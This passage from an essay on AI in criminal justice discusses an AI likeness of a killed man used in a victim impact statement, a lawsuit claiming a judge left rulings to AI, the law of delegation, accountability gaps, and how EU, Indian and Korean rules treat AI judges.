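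If only the victim can forgive, nobody can ever completely forgive a murder. Some people find this too bleak, while others think it is part of what makes murder so bad. Trudy Govier and Wilhelm Verwoerd soften it by pointing out that a killing also wrongs the people close to the victim, who can forgive what was done to them. Arizona law recognises something like this. The Arizona Court of Appeals' docket for *State v. Horcasitas* (2026) lists three people as crime victims, one with Wales's initials, and they had their own lawyer and filed their own brief.

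On this view, Wales could have forgiven Horcasitas for taking her brother from her, but she had no power to forgive him on Pelkey's behalf. At the hearing in Phoenix, she used her script to offer him Pelkey's forgiveness, though by her own account she wasn't ready to offer her own.

### Forgiving on someone's behalf

Charles Griswold, in his 2007 book *Forgiveness*, allows that someone may sometimes forgive on behalf of a victim who can't, if the two were close enough. The idea has some appeal. When a patient is unconscious, we let a relative tell the doctors what the patient would have wanted, and we treat the answer as more than the relative's opinion. A killer who sincerely repents has nobody else to ask for forgiveness. A sister may also know better than anyone whether her brother bore grudges.

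But a hospital needs a proxy because somebody has to decide whether to operate, whereas nobody has to decide whether Pelkey forgives Horcasitas. If that question is never answered, Horcasitas loses some comfort, and perhaps an argument for leniency, but he can still repent. The medical comparison also counts against the AI likeness, since the relative is supposed to report the patient's wishes and no hospital would want her to do so in an imitation of his voice.

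Proxy forgiveness is much more convincing when the victim has asked for it. In the early 1990s Christian de Chergé, the prior of a monastery in Algeria, expected that extremists might kill him, and he wrote a letter saying he hoped to forgive, with all his heart, whoever did. His family opened it after his death in 1996. Anyone who read that letter to his killers would have been delivering de Chergé's own message, and it wouldn't matter much if the reader were a machine with a copy of his voice. A judge can condemn Courtney for the community because the community appointed the judge to do it. De Chergé gave his readers something like that authority, but as far as the court knew, Pelkey hadn't given it to his sister.

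How a judge uses forgiveness also matters. Lang may have treated it as evidence that Pelkey was generous. For that, he needed only an accurate account of Pelkey, which Wales could have given without any power to forgive. Or Lang may have treated it as a reason for leniency, because the person with the most cause for complaint had given up his complaint. Even a good guess about what Pelkey would have done can't provide that reason. Lang's remark about not hearing Pelkey ask for the maximum sounds closer to the second use.

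Even real forgiveness from a living victim does not have to shorten a sentence, because a crime is also a wrong against the public. English courts consider how a crime has affected the victim's family but disregard the family's opinion about the sentence. A judge following that rule could have watched the whole video and ignored the part that moved Lang most.

### The same words from a sister and from a likeness

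Suppose Wales reads the script herself at the new hearing. If she says "Chris believed in forgiveness", she makes a claim about him that others can dispute, and the judge can ask how she knows. If she reads "I believe in forgiveness", everyone can see that she is speaking for Pelkey. When the likeness says it, the judge sees and hears Pelkey, and has to keep reminding himself that the opinion is Wales's.

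The first person in "I always have and I still do" adds a claim that no living person could testify to. Pelkey's family could testify that he had always believed in forgiveness, but not that he still did after Horcasitas shot him, which is the part that matters to Horcasitas.

*Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that courts should generally allow videos of an AI likeness, within limits set by the trial judge. Relatives in a homicide case already make a statement in the victim's place. Courts have also long accepted photographs of the dead, and later montages and videos, to remind the sentencer that the victim was a particular human being, and the post treats an AI likeness as the next step in that practice.

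This is a good defence of showing what Pelkey was like, but a weaker one of giving him new opinions. Photographs and home videos also show what he was like, and the appeal court allowed the genuine footage. Horcasitas's trial lawyer, Jason Lamm, complained in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Chris Pelkey's AI-generated victim impact statement draws criticism* that the gentle likeness contradicted witnesses who had described Pelkey challenging his client to a fight. A likeness that claims to be a truer picture of Pelkey than the one given at trial disputes that testimony, and the defence can't cross-examine it.

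The defence could have made its own likeness from the same photographs and voice, in which Pelkey apologised for getting out of his truck. Most people would have found this outrageous, but it would have matched the family's video in technical quality and perhaps had some support in the evidence. To choose between the two videos, the judge would have had to go back to the testimony of people who knew Pelkey or saw him that day, and neither video adds anything to that testimony. The family's version seems more acceptable because they loved him. That gives them a claim to be heard, and they can speak in their own names.

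### Words that work without authority

In "SuperMAX", a robot with his dead son's face tells Grayhorse that he is forgiven, and Grayhorse leaves the prison wanting to live. If only victims can forgive, the robot did not forgive him, but its words had exactly the effect the prison intended.

The philosopher J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* distinguishes what speakers do *in* saying something, such as promising or naming, from what they bring about *by* saying it, such as comfort or alarm. The first often requires authority. Austin imagined a stranger who smashes the bottle against a new ship and announces that he is naming it the *Mr Stalin*. The ship doesn't get the name, because he wasn't appointed to name it, but he could still upset the owners. Similarly, a likeness can't forgive anyone, but it can have every effect that forgiveness would have had.

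More data wouldn't turn a prediction of forgiveness into forgiveness. SuperMAX has a recording of the boy's whole life, so it could probably predict whether he would have forgiven his father far better than Wales could predict her brother's feelings. But a debtor still owes the money even if a bank's software predicts with 99% confidence that the creditor would cancel the debt.

Another difference is that the prison chose its words by working out what Grayhorse needed to hear, whereas Wales tried to write what her brother would have said. But Wales also told Gault that she meant to sway the judge, and she had earlier described her aim as to "make a judge feel", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Her two aims can conflict. A script true to Pelkey might have included some anger at being shot, which a script written to move a judge would probably leave out.

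Unlike Grayhorse, who believed that some part of his son was speaking to him, Lang knew he was watching an imitation. The video opened with a statement that it was artificial, and Lang's phrase "as you saw it" suggests he understood whose view of Pelkey he was getting. Yet he then spoke about what he had or hadn't heard Pelkey ask for. One judge's remarks are weak evidence about judges in general, and Wales complains that a soundbite misrepresents what Lang said over half an hour. Still, the remarks suggest that someone can know a voice is synthetic and still treat what it says as testimony. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, told CBS News that judges and juries, like everyone else, are used to believing what they see.

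Wales compared the video to a film and asked whether anyone leaves a film complaining that it was too powerful. People do cry at films while knowing that the actors are pretending, and it does them no harm. A widow who knowingly talks to a likeness of her husband may also get real comfort from it, and it is hard to see who could object. In both cases, the person affected chose to listen. In Lang's courtroom, the words affected the judge, but Horcasitas would serve any extra months that resulted.

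The appeal court's remedy may not undo that effect, because Lang has already seen the video. When Wales reads her script aloud, he may remember it in her brother's voice. A judge who had not seen the video could hear the words as Wales's own.

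## A judge accused of leaving her ruling to AI

In the Pelkey case, a machine supplied some of the words, but a judge made the decision. By contrast, T. Matthew Phillips claimed that Mari Parlade, a family court judge in Nevada, had relied "wholly on artificial intelligence" to decide motions in his divorce. He sued her, but on 12 August 2026 the federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case, *Phillips v. Parlade*. Navarro didn't decide whether Parlade had used AI, or whether a judge who did so would be breaking any rule.

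### Five motions and a missing heading

Phillips, who practises law in California but represented himself, had little evidence. According to Yona in *No Can Sue*, Parlade denied five of Phillips's motions together and called them "frivolous" because they lacked a heading that the local rules require, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips said the heading was there, but not in capitals. He inferred that a program had looked for the capitals and that Parlade had never checked.

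A person skimming five documents could also miss a heading. The mistake is more typical of a simple text search than of a chatbot, which would usually recognise the phrase in lowercase. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*, adds that no fact in Navarro's decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), a magistrate judge counted this as at least Phillips's tenth federal case over alleged misconduct connected with the state courts, and Phillips had won none of them.

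But the case failed because of judicial immunity, regardless of his evidence. Judicial immunity stops litigants from suing judges over their rulings, even when a judge has made a mistake, acted out of malice or exceeded her authority. Phillips relied on its two exceptions, which cover acts that aren't judicial and acts in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. He argued that a ruling nobody has thought about is not a judicial act, and that Parlade lost her jurisdiction by giving away "100%" of the decision.

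Berman reports that the court decided whether an act was judicial by asking whether it was a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether it concerned a case before her, and whether the dispute arose from dealing with her as a judge. A ruling on a motion easily passes this test. The test ignores how the judge reached the ruling, so a ruling made by coin toss would also pass. Phillips also cited no authority for his point about jurisdiction, and Navarro dismissed the case with prejudice, so he cannot bring it again.

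Immunity this broad can protect terrible decisions. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the precedent Phillips was trying to get round, the US Supreme Court protected a judge who had approved the sterilisation of a fifteen-year-old girl at her mother's request, without a hearing and without the girl's knowledge. The usual defence of immunity is that if every losing party could sue the judge, judges might favour whichever side seemed more likely to sue, and that losing parties can appeal instead.

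For this reason the ruling doesn't give judges permission to use AI, as Eugene Volokh, the law professor who drew attention to it, points out in Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. A litigant in Phillips's position can still appeal in the state courts or file a disciplinary complaint. An appeal would have suited his complaint better, because an appeal judge could check the motions for the heading without having to find out who or what had missed it. An appeal would help less if the ruling were correct and the litigant objected only that no person had made it.

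### When nobody has thought about a decision

An Australian court has accepted something like Phillips's argument. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that seemed to waive the interest on his tax debt. Most of the judges held that the tax office had never decided to waive it, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding, so he still owed the interest. Phillips wanted the principle that a decision requires thought to protect people from machines, but officials can also use it to disown what their machines send out.

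Anyone who relies on that principle also has to prove what went on in a decision-maker's head. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) describes a man who asked a federal court in California to set aside an arbitrator's award in his dispute with the games company Valve. He pointed out that the award contained false statements that nobody had presented at the hearing, and that ChatGPT had classified it as probably written by AI. The false statements are a fair reason for suspicion, although people also invent facts. ChatGPT's classification is very weak evidence, because chatbots are unreliable at recognising machine-written text. The court dismissed the claim on procedural grounds.

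His legal argument might have been stronger than Phillips's if he could have proved the facts. An arbitrator's power comes from an agreement between the parties, who can argue that they agreed only to a person's judgment.

### A delegate may not delegate

Lawyers have a Latin maxim for this objection, *delegatus non potest delegare*, meaning that someone who holds a power by delegation may not delegate it again. Suppose a collector asks a dealer to choose a painting for her. The dealer may send a driver to pick it up, since that takes no judgment about art, but he may not let the driver choose it, because the collector is relying on the dealer's taste. The main exception is consent. An assistant may choose the painting if the collector told the dealer he could use one, or if both knew that dealers always do.

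American law has applied the same idea to government agencies in a dispute about telephone switches. A 1996 statute required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts of their networks established phone companies had to share with new competitors. The FCC decided that competitors needed access to switches serving homes and small businesses across the country, then let state regulators make exceptions for local markets. The states could define a market almost however they liked. A company that objected to a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling, but had no assurance of ever getting one.

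The FCC argued that it could do this because the statute didn't forbid it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004). It said that an agency can normally delegate decisions to its own subordinates when the statute is silent, but needs positive evidence that Congress authorised it to delegate to outsiders, even state governments. Judge Stephen Williams explained that an agency clearly remains responsible for a subordinate's decisions, whereas delegating to outsiders blurs that responsibility. Outsiders may also pursue their own aims and depart from the statute's purpose.

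The court allowed outsiders to help an agency in three ways. The agency may make its permission depend on someone else's reasonable approval, as when drivers needed a permit from a nearby town before they could get one for a federal beach. It may have outsiders collect facts. It may also ask them for advice, as long as it doesn't "rubber-stamp" what it receives. A vague promise of final review is not enough to make the arrangement lawful.

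Stephenson (2021), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, admires this scheme but finds gaps in it. Williams, for whom he once clerked, gave no test for telling real consideration of advice from rubber-stamping. The scheme is also hard to reconcile with an earlier decision that let a federal board certify actuaries who passed a private society's exam, although the board had no direct part in designing or reviewing it.

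Stephenson also notes that the opinion gives no weight to expertise, although the FCC's main defence was that the states knew their local markets better. He thinks it may be worth losing some accuracy to stop agencies from avoiding hard choices. People who defend AI judges as more accurate sentencers make much the same argument as the FCC, and would need to explain why accuracy should count for more in a criminal court.

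The FCC could have reached nearly the same results lawfully. On Stephenson's reading, it could have asked each state for a report and recommendation, then issued its own decision, even if it accepted almost every recommendation. Every disappointed company would then have had an FCC decision to challenge.

### Clerk or contractor?

These rules govern agencies, so they wouldn't have settled a case like Parlade's, but they do raise the question of whether a judge's software is more like a subordinate or an outside contractor. Judges already rely on subordinates, such as the law clerks who draft opinions for them. If a program is like a clerk, a judge might need no special permission to use it. She could hand a decision to a program that is more like an outside contractor only if a statute allowed it.

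Williams's reasons for trusting subordinates don't fit a program well, even one that resembles a clerk because it runs on the court's computers and follows the staff's instructions. A judge can question her clerk, notice that he is careless and dismiss him. A model rented from a company also follows the company's instructions, and the company can change it overnight. This makes the program more like a contractor and makes drift from the statute's purpose more likely.

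The better question is what the program does. A judge who uses a calculator to take a quarter off 24 months hasn't delegated anything. If a program instead decides how much remorse is worth, somebody outside the courtroom may have made that judgment, and the court needs to know whether that person was a subordinate, a contractor or nobody at all. (Taylor's demand for public control over sentencing programs, in the case of Judge Joe, would rule out the last of these.)

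Senior judges have warned against relying too much on AI without saying how much is too much. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes an opinion by Judge Edith Jones about a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI as an aid in a Texas election case. Borrowing a phrase from a senator, she wrote that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". Browning (2025), in *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?*, similarly holds that final responsibility will always lie with "the flesh-and-blood judge". The Wisconsin court in Loomis's case took the same approach to risk scores when it told judges to give independent reasons for a sentence.

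All of this leaves responsibility with the judge but doesn't show whether she has decided the case herself. In some courts, simple arithmetic could show that she hasn't. Suppose a judge signs 60 drafted decisions in a six-hour day, which gives her six minutes for each. If the average file takes half an hour to read, she would need 30 hours to read them all, so she must be rubber-stamping most of them, even if she sincerely believes she is in charge. But enough reading time wouldn't prove that she had decided, because a judge who spends an hour on every file may still copy the program's answer.

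### Ethics sinks

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson worry that an organisation that treats its software as the decision-maker creates an "ethics sink", a gap in responsibility that people don't notice because they have assigned the responsibility to something that can't bear it. A claimant who is told that "the system" turned her down seems to have learned who made the decision, but she has nobody to blame or persuade.

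Véliz would say that software can't be responsible because it feels nothing. Schmitz and Bryson's argument doesn't depend on what machines feel. Organisations hold people responsible through penalties such as demotion, dismissal and prison, which work because people can't choose to stop minding them. An engineer can build a program that avoids penalties, but an operator can just as easily switch that response off, delete the program's memory or replace the program with a copy. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders suggested disconnecting or deleting artificial agents that misbehave. Schmitz and Bryson reply that this holds a program responsible only in the sense that swatting a fly holds the fly responsible.

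The argument depends on programs being easy to alter, so it might not apply to a machine with aversions that nobody could remove. But Incarceron's makers discovered too late the danger of a machine they couldn't correct, and few governments would want a judge like that.

Schmitz and Bryson don't conclude that governments should avoid AI. They think ethics sinks come from bad design, and propose three rules for preventing them:

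1. Keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects.
2. Make sure that people can verify what the system produces.
3. Use AI only where it doesn't weaken either of a bureaucracy's two purposes, which are carrying out the law faithfully and keeping government stable over the long term.

The word "just" in the first rule matters, because an organisation can also blame the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a machine they had little control over. The judge with six minutes per file may be one. Punishing her alone for a wrong decision would let whoever set her workload escape blame.

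Officials can follow the second rule without understanding a program's inner workings. If a program lists the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read the documents and check the list. Phillips's complaint is just as easy to check. Schmitz and Bryson think such checks will always be possible in a bureaucracy that works from readable laws and produces readable decisions. This seems too optimistic about sentencing. A judge can easily read "18 months", but she can't tell whether it is right without weighing the case herself, and then the program has saved her little work. A program that looks for a missing heading therefore meets their rule much more easily than one that chooses a prison term.

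The third rule counts against consistency, one of the main attractions of machine sentencing. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, and that some of them will question a bad order. If a hundred judges have to apply a cruel new law, a few will look for lawful ways to soften it, and their decisions may prompt a higher court or the legislature to reconsider. A single program would apply the law in all hundred cases without softening it. Variety also produces judges who are harsher than legislators intended, so the argument supports keeping some human disagreement but doesn't justify every disparity.

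### From a legislature to a second machine

When a judge hands a decision to a program, that program may hand part of it to another. Suppose a judge uses program A to propose a sentence for a dangerous driver like Courtney, and A queries program B about how much the driver's remorse should count. The table lists four questions about each handover.

| Handover | Did someone with the power to do so authorise it? | Do instructions limit it? | Can someone review the result? | Can someone take it back? |
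|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament to the court | Yes, by statute | Yes, through maximum terms and guidelines | Yes, on appeal | Yes, by changing the law |
| The court to program A | For advice, probably; for the decision, only if a statute says so | Only if the court has written clear ones | Only if the judge has time and can see what A relied on | Yes, while the court can still work without A |
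| Program A to program B | Not unless a person approved B | Only by whatever A asked | Only if A keeps a record of B's answer | Not reliably, if nobody knows that A uses B |

The way Parliament hands sentencing decisions to the court is the model for the other handovers. English law sets a maximum sentence of five years for causing serious injury by dangerous driving, guidelines narrow the judge's choice further, and appeal judges can correct the sentence.

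Nicholas Caputo's *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* offers some guidance on the handover from the court to program A. The paper is about using AI to regulate AI, but it draws its lessons from the law on human agencies, so most of them also apply to courts. American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates power. An instruction to find the guideline category, propose a starting point and list every fact used would come much closer to such a principle than an instruction to "suggest a fair sentence", which would hardly count as one.

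Agencies must also give their true reasons, and courts reject justifications that officials thought up afterwards. This rule helps judges supervise experts whose work they don't fully understand. Caputo hopes that methods for inspecting a model's reasoning could one day reveal more about why a machine reached a decision than we learn about an agency's reasons. Until they do, the rule is harder for machines to meet than it looks because, as Posner warned, a model's stated reasons may have had no part in its answer.

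His other suggestion is public participation. Before an American agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal and consider the comments it receives. A court could do the same before adopting program A. Defence lawyers might notice that the program counted unemployment against their clients, and victims might object that it ignored lasting injuries.

The handover from A to B is the weakest. Suppose A starts at 24 months and B's answer takes off six, so the judge sees a recommendation of 18. Another version of B would have taken off only three, and she would have seen 21. She would find neither number strange, and she can't see from her screen that the three-month difference depends on which version of B was running. Public control would also require an official to approve the weight that B gives to remorse, and if A selected B itself, no official has done so.

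### Can authority skip a machine that never held it?

A judge who asks A for advice doesn't give it the power to sentence anyone, so A can't pass that power on to B, however good B may be. Similarly, a house-sitter who has a key so that she can feed the cat can't give her friend permission to move in, even if the friend would look after the house better. The same would be true if A were a human clerk, so this objection doesn't depend on a defect specific to machines. It also doesn't stop a judge from using B's work, because the authority is hers if she knows about B's answer, considers it and adopts it.

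Some people will go further and say that no statute could give a machine authority, because holding a power means being answerable for its use. Schmitz and Bryson's argument about penalties supports this view.

The best reply is that no machine in the chain has to hold any authority. A legislature could enact that a sentence produced by an approved program, with the help of other approved programs, counts as the court's sentence. The sentence would then get its authority directly from the statute, and B wouldn't need any from A. In the same way, the house-sitter's friend may stay if the owner said in advance that friends were welcome. Australia already has a law like this for immigration, the Migration Act, which lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions and treats those decisions as the minister's own. The rule in *U.S. Telecom* is also compatible with such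 a law, because the court objected that Congress hadn't authorised the handover, and Congress could have authorised it.

This reply defeats the claim that one machine can never lawfully pass part of a decision to another, but it doesn't justify every chain of delegation that a legislature might approve. If a statute authorised A to use "any program that A selects", legislators would have consented without knowing to what, much as Delmar did at SuperMAX's front desk. American courts expect Congress to be especially explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. Caputo suggests that some decisions should perhaps stay with people, or at least under close human direction, and gives the military use of autonomous AI as an example. The decision to imprison someone seems a reasonable candidate too.

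Legislatures may also face limits on delegating their power. CEI, an American free-market group, pointed out in a Supreme Court brief that Congress is itself a delegate, since the people gave it its powers through the Constitution, and argued that the old ban on sub-delegation therefore binds Congress too. John Locke had made a similar point about the power to make laws. Reason Foundation disagreed in its own brief in the case, *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, arguing that courts should ask whether Congress has given away too much power, not who received it. On that view, giving power to a machine would raise no special problem. The Supreme Court upheld the disputed scheme in 2025, partly because the private company involved only advised the FCC, so the decision doesn't show what Congress could hand over completely.

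The European Convention on Human Rights entitles people on trial to an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. A program named in a statute might well be "established by law", but it would be harder to call it independent if a ministry or supplier could adjust it while cases were pending.

A law can expressly authorise a program to decide and treat its decision as the minister's. That determines who must defend the decision in court, but the minister still hasn't thought about it. This may be enough for a visa, but a criminal sentence is supposed to convey to an offender how wrong his conduct was, and a statute can't make it true that somebody considered that question.

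### The rules in late 2026

European law already accepts express authorisation to some extent. Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive (2016) applies to the authorities that investigate crimes and carry out sentences. It requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on someone, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene. A country could therefore automate some penalties under Article 11 if its legislature expressly authorised this.

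A decision that an official signs isn't "solely" automated, and Spanish prisoners have faced this gap with RisCanvi. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a similar gap in the general data protection rules, holding that a German agency's credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. If courts read Article 11 the same way, a risk score that staff almost never change might also count as a decision, and inmates would gain a right to human intervention.

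The EU AI Act (2024) deals with courts more directly, but it doesn't explicitly ban AI judges. It classifies AI that helps judges interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as "high-risk". Suppliers and users of these systems must keep records, provide for human oversight and guard against automation bias. The statement that the final decision must remain human appears in the preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself. The Act also requires a supplier of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the companies that provide its components. Those agreements would help a court find out about program B, but the requirement suits components chosen in advance much better than helpers that a program picks while it is working.

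Most of this doesn't apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as courts and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Schmitz and Bryson cite the Act as proof that legislators can require enough oversight to keep people responsible, but no one can see whether this works in European courts until the duties apply there.

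One part of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The Sibyl System in *Psycho-Pass* would be illegal. RisCanvi probably isn't, because it also considers what inmates have done, and the Act lists tools that predict reoffending in this way as high-risk systems.

Judges' associations have taken a simpler position in the Ljubljana Statement of May 2025, which says that AI should never replace human judges. The statement has no legal force, and judges obviously have a stake in the question.

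In June 2026, the AI committee of India's Supreme Court published much stricter draft regulations for consultation. The blogger rawveg (2026) describes and quotes them in *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*. The draft would let courts use AI for scheduling, transcription, translation and legal research. No AI system could decide a case, pass a sentence, or score anyone's risk of reoffending, suitability for bail or credibility as a witness. Because the draft limits "every" AI system to assisting people, it would cover program B as well as program A. It also bars any authority from relaxing these bans, although a court that makes regulations can usually replace them later.

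The draft would ban machine decisions even though India has more than 56 million cases waiting and had good reason to want faster judges. People who wait years for a trial, some of them in jail, may see delay as a greater danger than a machine's decision. Judges could still use AI for typing and translation, which could shorten the queue.

South Korea has left the question more open. According to Choi and Oh (2026), the country's Supreme Court adopted a staged plan for AI in December 2025 that includes improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending, a use that India's draft forbids. Choi and Oh also find that Korean lawyers and engineers have studied the prediction of court decisions almost entirely separately. No study had both an engineer and a jurist as authors, and no legal study tested a Korean model.

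Choi and Oh propose that designers treat guilt, the choice of legal provision and the sentence as three separate tasks for a program. This would make delegation easier to control, because a legislature could authorise a program to help find the right provision without authorising it to determine guilt or the length of a prison term.
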